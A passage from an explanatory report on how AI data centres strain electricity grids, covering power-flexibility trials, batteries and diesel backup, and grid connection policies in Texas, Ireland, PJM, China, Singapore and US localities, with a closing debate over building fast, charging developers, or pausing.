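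A later trial used 96 newer chips in London, with a total power of 130 kW. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, report cutting power use by 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. In a surprise test based on a 2019 lightning strike, the cluster shed about 30% of its load within 40 seconds. High-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed, while the software slowed or delayed the others. The cluster met more than 200 power targets over five days, although the software had no advance information about when jobs would start or finish.

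Khanal and colleagues also moved 10% of live requests from a cluster in Virginia to one in Illinois during a winter peak, and report that users' waiting times hardly changed. Both clusters are on the PJM grid, so the move could relieve power lines in Virginia but would not reduce PJM's total demand.

These are useful demonstrations, but most of the researchers work for Emerald AI, which develops the control software. A 1 GW campus is also nearly 8,000 times the size of the London cluster. The trials mixed many small jobs, so the software could slow the least urgent ones. A campus devoted to a single training run has no lower-priority jobs to pause, and slowing some of its chips may delay all the others. The cuts were also much smaller than the 90% cuts that Johnson and colleagues find most regions would need in at least one hour.

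Some companies have gone beyond trials. Google has reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the south-eastern United States, Europe and Taiwan, according to Norris and colleagues. In August 2025, it announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce machine-learning work when their grids are under strain. In September 2026, Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI helped launch the AI Energy Management Alliance, which says that flexible operation could fit about 100 GW onto the existing American grid. Johnson and colleagues estimate the practical total at about half that, even with ideal siting.

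### Would companies agree to it?

Mytton's *If only data centers would participate in demand response*, a response to the Duke report, argues that data centres are unlikely to take part in any meaningful way and that the research ignores commercial realities. The revenue lost when chips sit idle supports this view. At the $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt estimated earlier, an hour's computing brings in about $1,100 to $1,400 per megawatt. The electricity for that hour might cost $60, so no operator would pause paying work just to save on power.

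Flexibility makes more commercial sense if it gets a campus connected sooner. Walsh, Farmer and colleagues (2026) argue that large customers who commit to cutting their demand can connect faster and at lower cost. A 1 GW campus that gave up 0.5% of its computing would lose $50 million to $60 million in revenue a year, but opening a year earlier could bring in $10 billion to $12 billion. The commercial objection to flexibility is therefore weak where the wait for a full connection is long, but stronger once the campus has that connection or if its customers' contracts promise constant service.

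Moving computing work to another site has a cost because that site needs free servers. If a company kept 10% of a $30 billion campus in reserve for this purpose, $3 billion of investment would earn nothing most of the time. The receiving site could instead pause its own less urgent jobs, but some work would still be delayed.

Network delay and data laws further limit where computing can run, though they may matter less than they seem to for ordinary text requests. When Li and colleagues blocked some routes between continents, emissions at the highest-emitting site hardly changed under the fairness rule, because requests could still move freely within each continent. A law that kept data in a single country would be much more restrictive.

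### Batteries or backup diesel?

A battery lets a data centre cut its grid demand without slowing any jobs. If the 1 GW campus from earlier sections draws 800 MW, a 25% cut for three hours takes 600 MWh of storage. Covering all 800 MW for eight hours, the longest event Johnson and colleagues find with 50 GW of new load, would take 6,400 MWh.

The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. These could help a great deal or very little, depending on how long they can supply that power, which the figure does not include. Batteries installed to smooth power swings of a few seconds may run down within minutes.

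Grid operators also rate batteries differently. According to Khanal and colleagues, PJM's rating for a four-hour battery falls from 59% of its maximum output in 2028/29 to a projected 22% in 2038/39, while Korea counts the full output. Johnson and colleagues find that the first 10 GW of new load would need no cuts, mostly because existing batteries elsewhere on the grid, in California, Texas and the southern Mountain states, could discharge when supply was tightest.

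Many data centres can lower their grid demand more cheaply by running their emergency diesel generators than by pausing servers, and the effect on the grid is the same. Suppose the campus used diesel for 0.5% of its yearly electricity, or 35 GWh. At 700 g/kWh, the generators would emit about 25,000 tonnes of CO2, less than 1% of the campus's annual total on a typical gas-heavy grid. But at 6 g/kWh, roughly the American limit for large emergency diesels, they would emit about 210 tonnes of nitrogen oxides. Much of that could be released close to people's homes on hot afternoons when smog is already bad. A contract that requires only lower grid demand would allow this, unless the site's air permit forbids it.

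### What would flexibility change in PJM and Korea?

Khanal and colleagues modelled the PJM and Korean power systems with their 30/50/20 split. In 2038, flexible data centres lower total annual cost by 6.0% in PJM and 2.5% in Korea, compared with data centres that never adjust. About two-thirds of each saving comes from needing less capacity. PJM avoids building 44 GW of gas plants, and Korea avoids about 6 GW of batteries. In Korea, data centres also move work from the evening and night to midday, when solar power is plentiful.

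The PJM result depends on data centres cutting 36.5 GW of their 74.8 GW load, nearly half, in each of the ten most strained hours. Six of those hours fall on a single August day. As a share of load, the cut is about twice that achieved in Phoenix, and it is on a far larger scale.

PJM's emissions also rise by 33%, from 411 to 547 Mt a year, because old coal plants run more in place of efficient gas plants that would otherwise be built. The saving is $3.6 billion a year, which the harm from the extra CO2 would outweigh if it exceeded about $26 a tonne. The result assumes that the coal plants stay open and that PJM has no carbon limit. Korea's model includes a binding cap on emissions, which rules out a similar increase.

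Moving computing work between sites in PJM saves money mainly because states have different clean-power laws. Most of the work that moves leaves Virginia, and much of it goes towards Ohio, where the renewable requirement ends after 2026. When Khanal and colleagues kept moved work subject to its home state's requirement in their 2028 model, the amount moved fell from 9.6 to 1.6 TWh. By Muller's state averages, moving a megawatt-hour from Virginia to Ohio would raise its air pollution damage from $19 to $31.

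## How are governments steering or limiting the load?

Most data centre operators can choose whether to slow their computing when the grid is short of power, but a government can require this as a condition of connecting to the grid. Governments also use connection rules to screen out speculative requests, make data centres bring new power supply, and steer them towards regions with spare grid capacity. A few have stopped approving new sites, at least temporarily.

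### Filtering the queue in Texas

Texas enacted Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. New customers of 75 MW or more must pay at least $100,000 for a connection study, show that they control the land, put up financial security and disclose any similar requests pending elsewhere. Large sites that connect after 2025 also need equipment that lets the utility cut their supply in an emergency.

The study fee will hardly deter a developer planning to spend billions of dollars, so the filter depends mainly on the security and the disclosure. Britain's regulator, Ofgem, has proposed a much larger charge. According to Zhou and Zou, developers would pay a commitment fee of 2.5% to 7.5% of the average cost of a data centre project. If that average were £2 billion, the fee would be £50 million to £150 million.

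ERCOT is also changing how it studies requests for grid connections. Suppose one part of the grid has room for 1 GW more, and three developers each want 800 MW. If engineers study the requests one at a time, the first fits, the second needs a new line and the third needs a bigger one. If the first developer then drops out, the other two studies are wrong and must be redone. In a batch study, engineers model all three requests together, plan one set of upgrades and tell each developer how much power it can have and when.

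The queue had grown to 438 GW, more than double its size in late 2025, by the time Texas approved its first batch process, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. BloombergNEF finds no evidence yet that this first round, known as Batch Zero, has helped. It is too early to blame the law, because regulators spent much of its first year writing the rules.

### How Ireland moved from a halt to "bring your own"

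In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told network companies to judge each data centre's connection application by whether the local grid was short of capacity and whether the site could generate its own power or cut its demand. The grid operator, EirGrid, then effectively stopped offering new data centre connections in the Dublin area and indicated that this would last until about 2028, although Ireland never banned new data centres there by law.

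Existing contracts stayed valid, so data centres that already had a grid connection kept using more of their contracted capacity. Their share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. Some developers without a grid connection planned to generate all their own power using gas from the gas network.

On 12 December 2025, the CRU set new terms for connecting data centres to the grid. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Power Before Revenue* (2026), a campus must provide generation or storage equal to the most power it will take from the grid. Zhou and Zou explain that this capacity must be dispatchable, meaning it can respond when the grid operator calls on it. Within six years of connecting, the site must also match at least 80% of its annual demand with renewable electricity generated in Ireland.

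Under the rules, a campus that can draw 100 MW and uses 0.7 TWh a year needs 100 MW of generators or batteries, plus 0.56 TWh of renewable power a year, roughly the output of a 220 MW onshore wind farm. BloombergNEF expects the rules to encourage investment in gas plants as well as renewables. The gas plants' emissions will depend on how often they run. At 500 g of CO2 per kWh, 100 MW of gas generators would emit about 5,000 tonnes in 100 hours at full power, but 350,000 tonnes if they supplied all the campus's electricity for a year.

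The 80% rule counts renewable power over a year, so it has the weakness of annual matching described earlier. But it requires the renewable supply to be additional, which most American rules do not. The policy is only a year old, and what developers build under it will not be clear for several more years.

### PJM's plan to buy the missing supply

In January 2026, the Trump administration and the governors of all 13 PJM states called for an emergency auction of new power supply. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) argues that large customers should be able to "build, bring, or buy" the capacity they need and should pay for it. Some states now require large customers to bring their own supply, and Delaware was the first to do so, in August, according to Arshad.

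PJM's main response is the backstop purchase mentioned earlier. Its board considered a voluntary scheme, but PJM (2026) says this would not have guaranteed enough capacity to cover the shortfall. Under the terms in *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (PJM, 2026), PJM would sign contracts of up to 15 years with new power plants or other new supply. Each supplier would name its own price, but the average could not exceed $555 per megawatt-day, about 70% above the price in July's capacity auction.

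The contracts would only top up what a plant earns in the ordinary auctions. If a developer's price is $500 and the auction price is $325, customers pay the remaining $175. If the auction price is $550, the developer returns $50. At the $555 ceiling and July's auction price, the top-up would cost about $570 million a year for the full 6,831 MW, or about $53 million for the 630 MW that PJM may now need.

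A developer whose plant is late would pay a penalty of 20% of its contract price, and would lose the contract after three years of delay. Even so, the backstop may not close the gap in time, because the shortfall is for 2028/29 and plants could qualify if they opened as late as June 2032. PJM would choose the earliest plants first, but developers might not offer any early ones.

The plan ran into trouble over who would pay. The American Public Power Association notes that state action is essential because PJM bills the companies that supply retail customers and cannot bill data centres directly. PJM would divide the cost among local areas according to how much their demand is growing. If a utility did not then assign its share to data centres, everyone in the area would pay, including households.

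Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, reported that PJM said success depended on states protecting their customers from these costs. FERC was not satisfied with that. At the end of September, it approved only part of the plan, and PJM postponed the auction (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). Howland reported in November that the consultancy ICF thinks a revised version of the plan reduces the risk for utilities.

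### Connections that the operator can cut

With a firm connection, the grid operator must supply a campus even at the yearly peak, which may require new lines and power plants. The campus can open before these are ready if it has a non-firm connection, which lets the operator cut its supply during shortages.

PJM proposed a version of this for generating capacity. Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation* explains that a new campus without capacity of its own or through the backstop could still connect but would face cuts whenever the region ran short. The rule would have covered sites that opened after 1 June 2027, according to Howland. PJM (2026) presented it as a way to let large customers connect faster without risking reliability.

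On 9 October 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads. It said the curtailment rules intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). States regulate electricity sales to final customers, and cutting off a data centre affects such a sale. The plan would also have treated a new campus that brought no capacity worse than an older one of the same size that had brought none either.

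FERC has allowed other kinds of non-firm service. In December 2025, it ordered PJM to create transmission services for data centres that share a site with a power plant. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) describes one that is non-firm only until the grid upgrades are finished and another that stays non-firm. In June 2026, FERC approved a conditional service for large customers in the Southwest Power Pool, according to Troutman Energy Report. These services limit access to transmission lines, which FERC clearly regulates. None has run long enough to show how much sooner it lets data centres open.

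### The federal orders of June 2026

In October 2025, the US Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider further action on connecting large customers to the transmission system. FERC (2026) responded on 18 June with six orders, one for each regional grid operator under its authority. The orders describe "a host of urgent challenges" in serving large customers reliably and affordably. They cover customers with a peak load above 50 MW, according to the law firm White & Case.

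FERC did not write a national connection rule. It found that the operators' existing rules appeared inadequate and told them to defend or change them. Utility Dive lists the subjects:

- faster studies, including of technologies that get more out of existing lines
- protection for other customers against cost shifts
- rules for data centres with power plants on site
- transmission services for flexible customers
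- a way to study new power plants together with the large customers near them

Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, note that FERC's instruction to grid operators stopped short of what the administration wanted but left the operators on a "short leash". FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if they failed to act.

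The operators replied in November. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM proposed to study new power plants and large customers together in a one-year review. Engineers currently assess a data centre campus separately from the plant meant to supply it, which the proposal could change. But the wait would still exceed a year, because equipment takes longer than that to arrive.

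FERC also denied a complaint from PJM's market monitor that sought to let PJM turn customers away, according to RTO Insider. Governor Shapiro of Pennsylvania agreed with the monitor that PJM had no way to control the pace of growth, but he opposed "rationing" connections and wanted rules that would bring new power plants sooner.

### Steering computing to the west of China

China's "East Data, West Computing" programme, launched in February 2022, tries to move the load to places with more land and energy. The government named eight national computing hubs, including Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, and used permits, land, power prices and new fibre links to draw data centres there. Work that needs quick responses was to stay near the eastern cities, while storage, batch jobs and model training moved inland.

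Targets set in late 2023 called for the hubs to take at least 60% of China's new computing capacity by the end of 2025, and for green electricity to supply more than 80% of the power at their new data centres. The 60% target is a poor measure of the shift to the west, because three of the hubs are around Beijing, Shanghai and the southern Pearl River Delta.

Data centres moved inland faster than demand did. By some estimates, many western sites were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity in 2025. Local governments had competed to build them, sometimes before they had customers or the right chips, and many companies preferred to keep their computing close by.

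Moving data centres west does not automatically cut emissions either. Inner Mongolia has excellent wind and sun, but its grid still relies heavily on coal and emits roughly 700 g/kWh on average, compared with about 450 in the southern province of Guangdong. A data centre that moves west can save a lot of carbon if it uses wind power the grid would otherwise have wasted, but it may emit about 50% more than before if it draws on the local grid.

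### Stopping, then choosing, in Singapore

Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 and reopened applications in 2022, selecting proposals by competition rather than in order of application. In July 2023, it chose four with a combined capacity of about 80 MW, a small addition to the roughly 1.4 GW already there. In a 2024 plan, the government promised at least 300 MW more. A second competition, for at least 200 MW, opened in December 2025. Proposals had to achieve a PUE of 1.25 or better and use low-carbon sources for at least half of their electricity.

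A competition gives the government more control than a fee would. BloombergNEF notes that applicants in Singapore must serve national strategic objectives, while Spain ranks applications by sustainability and Germany's grid operators favour projects that are ready to build. None of the three considers how much a company would pay, though the power company EDF does when it offers sites in France. Officials can use this discretion to reward clean power, but also to favour well-known companies or projects that only sound strategic.

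### Moratoria and zoning in the United States

Most American limits on data centres are local. In March 2025, Loudoun County in Virginia ended the automatic right to build data centres on land zoned for them, so each new proposal needs a vote by the county board. St Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium that August. A moratorium stops all applications for a fixed time, usually so officials can write new rules, while zoning can restrict data centres permanently or one site at a time.

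On 3 November 2026, voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Arshad reports. Opposition was probably already strong in the places that held votes, but a University of Pennsylvania survey that summer found that 61% of adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centres in their area.

Lawmakers in several states, including New York and Georgia, proposed statewide pauses on new data centres in early 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders supports a federal pause, which the Washington Examiner's *Powering AI data centers with free market reforms* opposes. Developers can also appeal local refusals in court, as one did within weeks in Archbald.

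### Which policies have shortened the wait?

BloombergNEF reviewed connection policies in 17 markets for a November 2026 study that Bloomberg Philanthropies commissioned. It concluded that most of the policies are too new to judge their effects on waiting times or emissions.

| Policy | Evidence on speed | Likely effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a project is ready | Little sign of faster connections | Little direct effect |
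| Deposits and minimum payments | Ohio's queue shrank by more than half | Little direct effect |
| Batch studies | No evidence of a benefit yet in Texas | Little direct effect |
| Competitions | Still emerging | Depends on what the government rewards |
| Bring your own generation | Can speed up access | Often more gas in the US, gas and renewables in Ireland |
| Non-firm connections | Can speed up access | Depends on whether sites pause work, use batteries or burn diesel |

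The evidence is strongest for financial commitments, but it shows only that they shorten the queue for grid connections. A shorter queue should help engineers reach serious projects sooner, though nobody has yet shown that it has sped up connections for Ohio's data centres. If the real constraint is a missing transmission line, removing speculative requests clarifies which projects need the line but doesn't connect them sooner.

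Requirements that data centres bring their own generation are the most likely to encourage gas plants. Many American regions accept any kind of new plant, and developers in a hurry usually choose gas. PJM's fast track for power plants has a similar effect. It will accept up to ten requests a year for two years, from plants of at least 250 MW that can open within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). *PJM Reforms In Progress* (2026) says these terms essentially restrict the participation of batteries and renewables. Smaller projects can still use the ordinary process, which attracted 715 applications totalling 201.5 GW in its first round under new rules, according to Power Magazine.

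Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary (2026) argue in *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* that in the United States, faster grid connections usually help the climate where the alternative is a developer's own gas plant. But BloombergNEF warns that in emerging markets with coal-heavy power and quick connections, faster access can increase fossil generation unless clean supply grows too.

### Does a limit in one region push load to another?

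Singapore and Johor are the clearest case of displacement. Johor had about 10 MW of data centres two years into Singapore's pause. Its capacity then grew to hundreds of megawatts within four years, much of it for companies that wanted to be near Singapore.

The load moved from Singapore to a dirtier grid in Peninsular Malaysia. Singapore's gas plants emit about 400 g/kWh, while the peninsula's grid averages roughly 600 to 750, depending on how analysts count. On these averages, each terawatt-hour that moves adds about 200,000 to 350,000 tonnes of emissions. The load also moved to a country where average income is a small fraction of Singapore's.

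Singapore's pause caused only part of Johor's growth, since Singapore never had room for many of the larger projects. Johor's government also wanted the investment, at least at first. In 2024, it set up a committee to screen applications and soon rejected about 30% of them, largely over water and power. Developers rejected in Johor may turn to Indonesia, which also relies heavily on coal.

The effect of Dublin's halt is harder to see. Companies kept expanding at sites with existing contracts, and those that looked abroad could choose from most of Europe. Ireland's grid emits roughly 250 g of CO2 per kWh. Based on average grid intensity, running a terawatt-hour of computing in Britain instead of Ireland would avoid about 125,000 tonnes of CO2, and running it in Sweden about 240,000, while running it in Poland would add about 300,000. Many of the alternatives have cleaner grids, and most are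 not much poorer than Ireland. Within Ireland, developers have proposed campuses in the west, which is closer to the wind farms but has less infrastructure.

Data centres can also stay in a region but generate their own power instead of drawing it from the grid. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, forecasts that on-site power will supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028. It suggests that more than 40 GW of data centres could run this way by 2028, far above the IEA's estimate for 2030. These data centres would usually emit more than they would on grid power, and the pollution may be closer to people's homes.

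Town and county limits probably displace the most projects, because a developer can try again a few miles away. Wealthier places can generally afford to oppose a project for longer, so it may end up in a poorer one. A limit that covers a whole grid region leaves developers fewer nearby alternatives, but it makes on-site gas generation and foreign sites more attractive.

### Build fast, make them pay, or pause?

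Advocates of building fast base their case on the value of the computing. The America First Policy Institute argues that countries able to power advanced computing will lead in commerce and defence. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* projects that Northern Virginia's cluster will reach 20 GW or more by 2030 and recommends that the federal government make supplying power there faster a central aim. On this view, the shortage comes from too little building, and limits on demand mostly lead developers to build campuses abroad or rely on private gas plants. A larger grid would also serve factories and electric cars if AI demand fell short of expectations.

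This argument strongly supports faster permits and new transmission, which would help almost everyone, but it is weaker support for connecting every campus now. New supply also requires turbines and transformers, which permits do not provide. Until that supply arrives, other customers face higher prices and a greater risk of shortages.

The figures support requiring data centres to pay for new capacity and supply clean power. At PJM's ceiling of $555 per megawatt-day, a megawatt of new capacity costs about $200,000 a year, or roughly 2% of the revenue from a megawatt of AI computing. Matching its use with clean power every hour might add another 1% or so. A combined cost of about 3% of revenue would probably deter only weak projects.

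A company can pay for a wind farm or reactor today and still wait years for it to open, so a strict rule that it must open before the data centre could amount to a pause on new data centres. The American version also has a large gap, since the Energy Department wants large customers to pay for new power but does not require that power to be clean.

Supporters of a pause can point out that many of the effects of data centres are hard to reverse. A gas plant lasts 30 years, and nobody can undo the harm to people who breathed its exhaust. Campuses that connect this year may escape the cost rules that regulators are still writing. Forecasts are also poor. The America First Policy Institute cites an Energy Department finding that projections of added American data centre demand by 2030 range from about 35 to 108 GW. A year's delay would let planners see which projects are real before other customers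 pay for them.

Singapore's pause on new data centres ended with better terms, but it lasted more than two years and the government then approved very little new capacity. Ireland's halt around Dublin lasted longer and did not affect existing contracts, so consumption kept rising throughout. A pause is easiest to justify where the grid has no spare capacity, the government sets an end date and officials use the time to write rules or build power lines. Where a grid has spare clean power, turning away a data centre may send it somewhere with dirtier power.
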